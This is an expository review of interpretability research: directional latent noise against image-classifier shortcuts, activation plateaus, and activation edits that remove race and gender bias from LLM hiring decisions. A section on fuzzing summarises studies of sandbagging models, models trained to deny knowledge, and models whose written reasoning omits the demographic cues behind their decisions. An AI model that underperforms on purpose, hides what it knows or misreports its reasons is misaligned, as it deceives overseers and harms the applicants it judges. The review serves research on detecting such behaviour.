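The most developed use of directional noise against shortcuts is a training method for image classifiers that relies on a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latents, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from them. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and training penalises any departure from independent standard normal distributions. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor β. A larger β makes the encoder more likely to use separate latents for separate properties, such as a digit's colour and slant. Researchers call such a latent space *disentangled*.

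Two earlier methods used these latents to isolate shortcuts. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) divided the latents into two groups and let a classifier use only the first, while the decoder used both. In celebrity photographs where a small blue patch went with blond hair, the patch ended up mostly in the first group. To confirm this, they kept the first group, replaced the second with random noise and decoded the result. The faces changed completely, but every picture still had the patch. They then trained a second classifier on the second group, which contained little of the shortcut.

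In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) aimed only to find shortcuts. They ranked a variational autoencoder's latent variables by how well they separated the classes, varied the top few one at a time, and had a person inspect how the decoded image changed. In a dataset of lemons, one highly ranked latent variable controlled the zoom. Bad lemons tended to be photographed closer up than good ones, a shortcut that the researchers believe nobody had identified before.

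### SITAR

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, neither remove the shortcut's latents nor ask a person to identify them. Their method, SITAR, adds noise to the latents during training so that the classifier learns to depend less on the ones that look like shortcuts. It treats a latent as a likely shortcut if it correlates strongly with the label. For each batch of images:

1. The encoder turns each image into latents z with means μ.
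2. SITAR gives each latent j a score vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|, the absolute correlation between its mean and the label y.
3. It adds noise in proportion to the scores: z̄ = z + α(v ⊙ e). Here e is a vector of independent standard normal draws, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α sets the overall strength.
4. The classifier processes both the clean latents z and the noisy latents z̄.
5. Training minimises the autoencoder's usual loss plus two terms. The first is the cross-entropy of the prediction from z̄, which rewards correct answers under noise. The second is ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖², the squared change in the classifier's outputs, multiplied by a weight λ.

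The variance formula shows what the second term does. The noise on latent j has standard deviation αvⱼ, so for small α the average squared change is

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² ‖Jⱼ‖²

where Jⱼ is the list of slopes of the outputs with respect to latent j. Minimising this flattens the classifier along the latents with high scores. If a colour latent scores 0.72 and a shape latent 0.1, the same slope costs about 52 times as much along colour.

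Pal and colleagues prove a theorem that includes the first term as well. With λ = 1 and small α, the classifier's loss is approximately

cross-entropy + α² Σⱼ vⱼ² (Sⱼ + ½Kⱼ)

Sⱼ is a weighted squared slope. It is never negative, so Pal and colleagues accurately describe it as a penalty on slope. Kⱼ is a curvature term, the sum over classes of the second derivative of each class's output times the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that output. Pal and colleagues describe it as a penalty on curvature, but it can have either sign, because the gradient is negative for the correct class and positive for the others. Minimising Kⱼ therefore doesn't always make the classifier flatter.

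Most of the effect on the slope comes from the second loss term. With two classes, the cross-entropy contributes at most a quarter as much to Sⱼ as the squared change does, and its contribution approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident. This is consistent with an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which SITAR did no better than ordinary training when λ was set to 0, even though noise was still added.

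The theorem is only a rough guide to some of the experiments, because it assumes small noise. In several tests on coloured digits, α was 1, so the noise on a colour latent with a score of 0.72 had a standard deviation of 0.72. That is not small compared with the standard deviation of the latents, which is about 1 if they match the target distribution.

### Results on coloured digits

The main controlled test used ColorMNIST, in which the classifier separates digits 0–4 from 5–9. Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits to match the label in a chosen share of the training images. A second test set reversed the relationship between colour and label. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and, after the slash, on the reversed ones.

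| Training images where colour matches the label | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 74.4% / 73.8% | 68.8% / 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% / 66.7% | 69.7% / 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% / 27.3% | 72.1% / 71.5% |
| 100% (no counterexamples) | 100% / 0.0% | 70.8% / 70.3% |

The last row is the most impressive, because SITAR's accuracy hardly depended on colour even though the training data contained no image in which colour pointed to the wrong label. Ordinary training on the same data produced a classifier that used only colour. The first row shows a drawback, since SITAR lost 5.6 percentage points on ordinary test images when there was no shortcut to remove.

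Simpler methods can come close when counterexamples are available. At 90%, Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that are difficult for a deliberately biased network, reached 69.6% on the reversed images. At 100%, there were no counterexamples to give more weight to, and it also fell to zero.

Two further tests support the claim that the noise must be directional. Adding equal noise to every latent did not improve accuracy on the reversed images, presumably because it penalised using shape as much as using colour. Lowering β until the latents were entangled also made SITAR fail. Accuracy on the reversed images fell to about 10%, which is what a classifier that used only colour would score on a test set where colour matches the label one time in ten. In an entangled latent space, information about colour is spread over many latents, so no single latent receives most of the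 noise.

### Results on photographs

Pal and colleagues ran two groups of experiments on photographs, with different training data. In the first, the networks learned from raw pixels, and the training sets contained no counterexamples. For instance, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. In the second, the autoencoder received features from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the experiments used the standard training sets, which include a minority of counterexamples. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

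| Task and shortcut | Input | Counterexamples in training | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | pixels | no | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Attractiveness, smiling | pixels | no | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Bird type, background | pixels | no | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Blond hair, gender | pretrained features | yes | 47.2% | not tested | 81.1% |
| Bird type, background | pretrained features | yes | 72.6% | not tested | 87.3% |

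On faces, SITAR roughly doubled or quadrupled the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training without any counterexamples. Its 4.5-point lead over Chroma-VAE on hair colour is less certain. The test set has only 180 blond men, and if they are the worst group, that lead amounts to about eight photographs.

On birds in pixel space, SITAR's 31.0% was the best result but still worse than guessing between two classes. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of disentangling a complex background in pixel space, and treat the 87.3% on pretrained features as confirmation. But the second experiment added counterexamples, used features learned from over a million photographs, and chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires shortcut labels for that set. Ordinary training improved from 23.9% to 72.6% under the new conditions, so most of the increase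 can't be due to SITAR. With counterexamples available, a standard method that retrains on the first network's mistakes also did about as well as SITAR, with 86.7% on birds and an identical 81.1% on hair colour.

SITAR gave a small gain in a test on medical images. The task was to recognise tumour tissue, and the shortcut was each hospital's way of staining and scanning its slides. On slides from two new hospitals, accuracy was 83.3% with SITAR and 81.6% with ordinary training, but SITAR's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across training runs.

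### Is the most correlated feature the shortcut?

SITAR depends on the assumption that shortcut latents correlate with the label more strongly than legitimate ones do. ColorMNIST is built to satisfy this assumption. A quarter of its labels are wrong, so the correlation between shape and label can be at most 0.5, while a colour that matches 90% of the labels has a correlation of 0.8.

The version with 70% matching is a harder test because colour's correlation with the label is only 0.4. SITAR still worked, probably because colour occupies one latent while shape is spread over several, each only weakly correlated with the label. If so, SITAR may be detecting properties simple enough to fit into a single latent, which include many shortcuts but also some legitimate features.

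The rankings that Müller and colleagues obtained with similar autoencoders give the assumption partial support. They used two measures of how well each latent separates the classes. On coloured digits, the shortcut latent came first on both. For gender in the celebrity photographs it came third on both, and for the background of the bird photographs it came second on one and third on the other. The shortcut was always among the top three in their six datasets, but something else often ranked higher. Under SITAR's rule, a legitimate feature with a higher correlation would receive more noise than the shortcut. (Pal and colleagues did find that gender had the highest score in their own celebrity experiment, which used a different autoencoder and plain correlation.)

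A more basic problem arises when the training set has no counterexamples. In the hair-colour task, every blond person was a woman and everyone else was a man, so the labels for "blond" and "woman" are identical. Because SITAR receives only images and labels, it would train the same classifier whichever task the researcher intended. If the classifier learns to ignore gender, it succeeds at classifying hair colour but fails at classifying gender. The data don't determine which feature is the shortcut, so Müller and colleagues argue that a person must make the final judgement.

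### Using noise as a diagnostic

SITAR trains a classifier to ignore a feature. Pal and colleagues did not design it to reveal which features a model uses, and its results don't show that noise can do this for an existing model. As with the corrections that retrain a network, the resulting classifier is not evidence about what any other classifier uses.

The variance formula still applies to any fixed model, so the method could be turned into a diagnostic. The researcher would leave the model's weights unchanged, add noise while it runs, and record how much the output varies instead of training the model to remove that variation. The method would also need four other changes.

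The direction has to come from the model's own activations, since an existing model has no disentangled latent layer. The obvious candidate is the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

The researcher should also choose the direction because it represents a suspected concept, not because it correlates with the correct answer. A lending model may reject older applicants even if age has nothing to do with repayment. SITAR's score for age would then be close to zero, even though age is the feature an auditor cares about.

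For a fair comparison between concepts, the noise added to each component should be proportional to how much that component naturally varies. Suppose the output has a slope of 2 along one direction, but the component along it has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across real inputs. That component contributes a standard deviation of about 0.02 to the output. A component with a slope of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 contributes about 0.5. Adding equal noise to both would make the first appear to matter four times as much as the second.

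A language model may store the same concept at many token positions. Noise at one position leaves the other copies intact, and independent noise at every position can cancel out. If a later layer averages over 100 positions, independent draws with s = 0.5 leave a standard deviation of 0.5/√100 = 0.05 in the average. Using the same draw at every position keeps it at 0.5.

The researcher should measure the output as a number, such as the probability of "approve". Sampled answers vary even without noise, so a researcher who uses them has to subtract that variation. The researcher then compares the result with the model's own account, as with an edit. A projection edit can show which way the concept pushes the decision.

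### Activation plateaus

The small-noise formula assumes that the output responds smoothly to small changes, but language models often hardly respond to them. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's and measured the change in the model's output. The output stayed nearly constant over a stretch, called an *activation plateau*, and then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights had no plateaus, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

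Small amounts of noise can miss a concept that the model uses if the output is flat around the component's current value. Suppose that a later layer rounds a component a to the nearest whole number, so that f = 2 × round(a), and that a is currently 1. The output changes only if the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. With s = 0.1 this happens in fewer than one run in a million, and the measured variance is zero. With s = 0.5 it happens in about a third of runs. An edit that sets a to 0 changes the output by 2, so the model does use the component. The small-noise formula correctly predicts zero variance, since the slope at a = 1 is zero, but the slope is a poor guide to whether the component matters.

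Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the damping depends on direction. There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Under superposition, concept directions overlap, so every active concept adds a little interference along the others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this interference while still responding to real changes along the concept directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this *feature-specific error correction*.

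They took 30 short text fragments and recorded each one's activation at the last token after an early layer. They then rotated the activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The angle at which this movement passed a threshold marked the edge of the plateau. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and fitted the formula

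(A/A₁)ᵖ + (B/B₁)ᵖ = 1

A₁ and B₁ are the amounts needed to reach the edge along each direction alone, and A and B are the amounts needed when the two are combined. If p = 2, the edge is an ellipse and neither direction is special. The small-noise formula also implies an ellipse, because it depends on the square of the perturbation. If p is above 2, a mixture of the two directions has to go further than either direction alone before the model responds.

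Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed concept directions from matched prompts that differed in features such as gender, sentiment or language. The median p was 2.30 for these directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for their strictest control, which used average differences between unrelated texts. These differences have the same general statistics as concept directions but no shared meaning. The result for concept directions held across six models. When the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

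The effect is consistent but small. In an even mixture, A/A₁ and B/B₁ both equal 2^(−1/p), so the mixture has to go 2^(½ − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction. For p = 2.3, that is about 4.6% further. The true effect may be larger, because an estimated direction is never exactly right. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions (12% to 15% further) and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along moderately misaligned ones.

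Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may not be error correction. The model may have learned to be generally robust to small disturbances, or its later layers may push unusual activations back towards the ones they normally receive. For a noise test, the damping matters more than its cause. They also report that, on one measure, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. A noise level high enough to leave the plateau along one concept direction may therefore have no effect along another.

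If low noise has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or the noise may have stayed within the plateau. Testing a range of noise levels to find where the output starts to vary is therefore more informative than testing one level. A high exponent p doesn't remove the need to check the direction. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

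Equal and opposite changes along a direction may also differ in how much they affect the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a result by Lindsey (2024) that removing a sparse autoencoder component affected the model's performance much more than doubling it. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Noise that is symmetric around zero averages the effects of increasing and decreasing a component, so it may make the component seem less important than removing it would.

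### How much noise a language model tolerates

Researchers who keep raising the noise until they see an effect will eventually damage the model. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, measured the usable range of noise for eight models. They added noise in all directions to each layer's updates to the residual stream, at the tokens of one sentence. The lower limit was the highest level at which the model identified which of two sentences had the added noise no better than chance. The upper limit was the last level before the model's accuracy on very easy comprehension questions fell below 95%.

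The usable range was narrow for every model, with the upper limit only about two to four and a half times the lower one. It also differed greatly between models. It was 0.001 to 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.14 to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, so a level with no measurable effect on Seed-OSS-36B would have disabled Mistral-Small-24B. These limits don't carry over to noise along a single direction, which disturbs much less of the activation, but they show that each model needs its own calibration. Asking easy questions under the same directional noise would provide an upper limit of the same kind. The researcher also needs a comparison with random noise of the same strength, to avoid mistaking a general disturbance for an effect of the concept.

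Fornasiere and colleagues also found that models can often detect disturbances to their activations. Without noise, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time when asked whether a sentence had been perturbed. At the upper limit of Gaussian noise, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time. A model's explanation might therefore change under noise because the model detects the disturbance rather than because the noise blurred a particular concept. It is safer to collect the explanation without noise and use the noisy runs only to test the decision.

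### Noise that makes models say more

Researchers have tried to uncover hidden information in language models by adding noise in no particular direction, hoping to disrupt whatever keeps the model from revealing it. This is called *fuzzing*, after a method of testing software with random inputs.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, by Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to models that deliberately underperform. Adding noise to a model's weights should normally make it worse at a task, so an improvement suggests that the model was holding back. As with the removal of an image shortcut, the evidence is stronger because the researcher predicts beforehand which way the result will change.

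*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes the experiment that comes closest to finding an unreported concept. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions after seeing examples in which a square marked the correct option. When a new question had the square next to a wrong option, the model usually chose that option, but when asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. Adding random vectors to its activations at layer 7 of 28 made it mention the square more often. With noise added but no square in the examples, it never mentioned one, so the noise wasn't producing the words by chance.

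Fuzzing works less well on models trained to keep a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second model then tried to guess the secret from their replies. Adding Gaussian noise at one layer helped little when the models were asked direct questions. The small gains came mostly from less coherent replies that contained a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", the second model guessed the user's gender more than 90% of the time. These models had learned to resist questioning, so they are a harder case than a model that merely leaves out a reason.

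Fuzzing is meant to make the model report more, and it works only if the hidden concept happens to appear in the text. Directional noise would instead test whether a decision depends on a chosen concept, regardless of what the model reports about it. A search of recent preprints found no study that uses noise along a chosen concept direction to expose an unreported concept in a language model, so this use of the method is untested.

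Planted hints, like those in Young's experiments, would make a good first test because the researcher already knows which of them changed the answer. The researcher could add noise along each hint's direction and count how often the method detects hints that changed the answer and how often it falsely flags hints that did not.

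## Removing race and gender directions from hiring decisions

The projection edit, unlike directional noise, has already been tested on language models in a realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same résumé under different names and found that interview decisions depended on the applicant's race and gender, though the models' written reasoning mentioned neither. Editing the activations along race and gender directions removed most of the difference in decisions. No single model went through both the reasoning check and the edit, because the check used commercial models and the edit, which requires access to activations, used four open-weight ones.

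### The hiring task

The study used up to 120 real résumés of IT workers. Each résumé appeared in versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. The race gap is the share of Black versions that the model recommended for interview minus the share of White versions. Each share is based on roughly 220 to 240 decisions, so one changed decision moves it by almost half a percentage point.

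Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. In the simple setting, the prompt gave no details about the employer. In the realistic settings, it named a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and included text about the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The model answered yes or no, either directly or after brief reasoning.

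In the simple setting, the average race gap was at most about 2 points in all four open-weight models, consistent with earlier studies in which anti-bias instructions worked. With Meta's details added, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to 11.6. In three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the gap was between 6 and 9 points. The largest difference Karvonen and Marks give, 12 points, is an average over the four instructions; with one of them, Mistral's gap was 14.9 points.

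Every substantial gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men. The cause is still unknown. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text, one possible cause, left the gaps in the commercial models about the same. The gaps also appeared with Palantir's text and a job in Texas.

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the race gap under Meta's details to between 0 and 4 points. Karvonen and Marks describe this as no measurable bias. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, whose gap averaged 3.9 points and had the same sign under all four instructions. Adding the top-10% rule brought the average gaps back to between 5 and 8 points.

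### What the models wrote

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it, in the conditions where the gap was statistically significant. Neither method found a response that mentioned race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In one setting, it recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often, and changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés. None of its reasoning for those 63 mentioned the applicant's demographics.

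In one of these pairs, the applicant had a long career in military IT. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview despite "some format issues". When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude cited the same military background and an outdated résumé format as reasons to reject him. The names differ in both race and gender, so we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. Some of the 63 decisions may also have changed by chance, and in those cases the model had no demographic influence to report. But chance would change decisions in both directions about equally often, so it can't easily explain a net gap of 10 points.

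Here the concept didn't appear in the reasoning at all, so the omission was more complete than in the experiments with planted hints, where models often mentioned the professor without giving the hint as a reason.

### The edit

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a separate dataset of short synthetic decision scenarios, which Tamkin and colleagues had built in 2023 to study discrimination. At each layer, the procedure for race is:

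1. Average the activations over all token positions for each group of inputs, which gives r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry of the result by σ, that entry's standard deviation: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001). Scale d to length one to get the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation h with h − (h·u − b)u.

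They did the same for gender and applied both edits at every token position in every layer. Step 4 is the projection edit used on the image classifiers, with the midpoint as the target. After the edit, the activation's component along u is the same whether the name is a Black or a White applicant's.

The component's target value matters because setting it to zero severely damaged the two Gemma-3 models, which stopped giving valid answers. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) had explained in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this can happen because typical activations are often far from zero. They named the alternative, measuring the component from a reference point in the data, *affine concept editing*.

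Suppose that the activations for one group average 52 along u and those for the other average 48. The edit moves an average member of either group by 2, to the midpoint of 50. Setting the component to zero would instead move everyone by about 50, more than ten times the difference between the groups. Gemma-2 27B and Mistral tolerated zeroing in preliminary tests. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are exceptionally large.

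Dividing by the standard deviation, which Karvonen and Marks call whitening, also reduced the damage to Gemma-3. Whitening gives less weight to entries that vary a lot across inputs, and those entries presumably carry a lot of other information. But it also makes the edit erase race less completely. Suppose the group averages differ by (4, 1) and the two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Whitening turns the difference into (0.4, 1), which points mostly along the second entry. After an edit along that direction, the group averages still differ by about (3.1, −1.2), so a linear classifier could still tell the groups apart to some extent. An edit along the unwhitened difference would have made the averages equal. Karvonen and Marks claim only to have neutralised race's influence on the decisions, not to have erased race from the models.

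### Gaps and costs after the edit

The table gives the race gap before and after the edit in three realistic settings, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favours Black applicants. In the third column, a college affiliation rather than a name signals race. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Meta, names | Meta, colleges | General Motors, top 10% | MMLU |
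|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks summarise the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is right for the averages, but after the edit the gaps run in opposite directions under different instructions and cancel when averaged. With names and Meta's details, the average race gap, ignoring its sign, fell from 11.6 points to 1.9 in Mistral and from 10.3 to 1.6 in Gemma-3 12B, which are still reductions of about 84%. Under single instructions, the largest remaining gaps in Gemma-3 12B were 4.5 points for race (in the college setting) and 5.4 for gender.

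The edit can also change how many applicants the model accepts overall. In the simple setting, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's details, they moved much more in some models, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of the bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black applicants fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, close to the White rate of about 33%. It can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, where the White rate rose from 48.3% to 66.9% and the Black rate from 58.6% to 67.1%. Closing the gap didn't require raising both rates well above where either had started, so the edit must have had some other effect as well. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most on MMLU.

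The narrower gap is still good evidence that the name affected the model's decisions through the edited components, because both versions of a résumé went through the same edit. A less plausible explanation is that the edit made the model less sensitive to small differences of any kind. Editing random directions by a similar amount would test this, but Karvonen and Marks report no such comparison.

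### Race inferred from a college

The college experiment is the most informative part of the study, because the résumés never stated the applicant's race and had no name to imply it. Karvonen and Marks removed the personal details and added a line saying the applicant was an active member of the "Alumni Tech Network" at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Applicants from the historically Black colleges had an advantage of 2.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the model, and the edit brought it to between −2.1 and 1.0.

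Changing the college shows that the affiliation influences the decision, but not which of the college's associations is responsible. The edit provides evidence about which one it is. The race direction came from scenarios in a different dataset, so it can't have picked up accidental features of these résumés. If moving the activation to a midpoint along that direction removes the advantage, the college line must affect the decision largely through something it shares with the racial cues in those scenarios, and race is the most natural candidate. Karvonen and Marks call this their strongest evidence, but accept that they can't definitively isolate race as the cause.

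The shared component could also contain prestige or region. Region is less likely, because Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. If the direction contained only region, its value would be about the same for both colleges in each city, and the edit would have no difference to remove.

Prestige is harder to rule out. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly comparable standing, but a model may rank them differently. Prestige could explain the observed advantage for Howard and Morehouse only if the model rated them above Georgetown and Emory. If it rated them lower, removing prestige would widen the gap. Race and prestige may also both have influenced the model. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B slightly favoured the predominantly White colleges under all four instructions, as expected if removing race had exposed a smaller preference based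 on prestige. However, the edit might also have overcorrected.

The model may also associate race with closely related ideas, such as disadvantage or the value of a diverse workforce. A Black-sounding name and a historically Black college could both evoke these ideas, so a race direction computed from names would include them too. Using a separate dataset doesn't help, because the association comes from the model rather than the dataset.

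Comparing two predominantly White colleges of very different standing could test the prestige explanation. If the race edit also shrank the gap between them, the direction would contain prestige. If the gap did not change, the racial explanation would be much stronger.

The experiment can't show where in the prompt the edit matters, because the edit is applied at every token. It changes how the model represents the college line, the company description, and the anti-bias instruction, which explicitly mentions race. Editing only the tokens of the college line would separate the effect of the applicant's apparent race from the model's response to the instruction.

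### Learned race subspaces

The results of Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, are less encouraging. They tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications where only the name suggested the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, the opposite direction from the larger models above. LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. (These are relative differences, not percentage points.)

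Each set of qualifications appears four times, each time with a name from a different racial group. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), multiplied by 100 and averaged over profiles. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions match, 43.3 if one differs, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's average of 13.54 on admissions therefore means its answer depended on the name for 27% to 31% of profiles.

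Anti-bias instructions didn't solve the problem. One raised Gemma's bias score on admissions to 23.07. Another made it reject every applicant, which gives a perfect score of 0, so the score is meaningful only alongside the acceptance rate.

Instead of subtracting average activations, Nguyen and Tan used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a subspace (a set of directions) from the effect that it has on the decision. The method uses pairs of applications. In one pair, the target is Gustavo, who has a grade average of 3.69 and whom Gemma rejects. The source is Mei, whose average is 1.73. If Gustavo's application carries Mei's name instead, Gemma accepts it. The search looks for a subspace R such that replacing only that part of Gustavo's activation with Mei's has the same effect:

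h′ = (part of h_target outside R) + (part of h_source inside R)

Training adjusts R to maximize how often the model's answer after the swap matches the answer it would give if the name had really changed. The source application has different qualifications so that copying all of it won't work as a solution. For example, copying everything from Mei's application, including her weak grades, would probably lead to a rejection.

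The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Gemma's middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, it reached 85% on admissions and 84% on hiring. LLaMA reached only about 72%. The search therefore found a part of Gemma's activation that largely reproduces the effect of changing the name. However, the best results came from subspaces of 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. These subspaces make up a quarter and a third of the activation, so they can hold much more than race.

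To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races. Gemma's bias score fell 57% on admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and 38% on hiring, from 8.55 to 5.31. LLaMA's fell by a third on admissions, from 14.20 to 9.58, but rose from 26.79 to 37.84 on hiring, where the edit reversed the bias. LLaMA hired 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants before the edit, and 20% of Asian and 85% of White applicants after it.

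Deleting the subspace worked better than averaging for Gemma in admissions decisions, with a score of 2.60, but it made the model reject every applicant in hiring decisions. Setting a single component to zero carries the same risk, which is likely greater with 500 components.

### Why one edit carried over and the other mostly did not

Nguyen and Tan then applied subspaces from one setting to another. The table gives their results for Gemma. "Random" means deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace, and the numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes in the acceptance rate.

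| Learned on → applied to | Score before | Race averaging | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 13.32 (−36.8) |
| Free text → bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) |
| Bulleted list → free text | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 11.99 (−42.3) |
| Race implied → race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) |
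| Race stated → race implied | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 17.36 (−9.9) |

Averaging lowered the score in every row, but several of these reductions are less impressive than they look. When the applications changed from free text to a bulleted list, the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%, which leaves little room for unequal treatment. Applying the admissions subspace to hiring lowered the score only modestly more than deleting a random subspace did. Because the race edit averages a subspace instead of deleting it, a better control would average a random subspace. In LLaMA, the subspaces didn't transfer usefully to any other setting.

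Stating the applicant's race explicitly also reversed Gemma's bias. Gemma had favoured White names, but when the application stated the applicant's race, Gemma admitted only 19% of White applicants and between 57% and 71% of applicants from the other groups. A name and an explicit label can therefore influence a decision in opposite ways, so removing a direction that reduces bias from one may not reduce bias from the other.

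Karvonen and Marks chose their synthetic dataset partly because of these results, as a harder test of whether an edit would carry over. Their edit did carry over, but the studies differed in too many ways to tell why. Karvonen and Marks used models about four to thirteen times as large, edited every token at every layer rather than the last token in one layer, and computed their averages from varied scenarios rather than a single template.

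The number of dimensions may be the most important difference. Choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space means setting 500 × 1,548 = 774,000 free parameters, and Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace on about 2,000 pairs. With that many parameters, training can easily fit details of one prompt format. Taking the difference between two averages involves no search, although the result can still pick up whatever else differs between the two groups.

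### Finding unreported concepts from inputs alone

An auditor without access to activations can still detect an unreported concept by changing only the inputs, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications. Their procedure is automatic and, unlike removing a concept direction, proposes which concepts to test.

The language model that proposes the concepts receives only 30 inputs, drawn from groups of similar ones, and none of the tested model's answers. The procedure then drops concepts that the tested model regularly cites as reasons. It tests the rest on growing samples of rewritten pairs and stops when the evidence is strong or a clear result becomes unlikely.

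The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose the decision changes for 85 of 1,000 résumés, with 60 changes favouring the female version and 25 favouring the male one. The effect is (60 − 25)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. If gender had no effect, each change would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split as uneven as 60 to 25 would be very rare. Because the procedure tests many concepts, it requires stronger evidence for each one.

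Arcuschin and colleagues found unreported hiring preferences for female applicants in five of seven models, and for Black applicants in five. The reasoning model QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, by 4.0 points, a preference that earlier work had not tested for. In loan decisions, both Gemma-3 models favoured a formal writing style. The hiring effects were mostly around 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found. Arcuschin and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' written reasoning, which had also reduced the gaps in the earlier study. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for only 67% of the detected biases, so the size of the others is uncertain.

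The procedure was tested on a model instructed to favour or disfavour certain concepts without mentioning them. The procedure found 85% of these hidden biases. When the model was instead told to state its biases openly, the procedure correctly excluded all of them.

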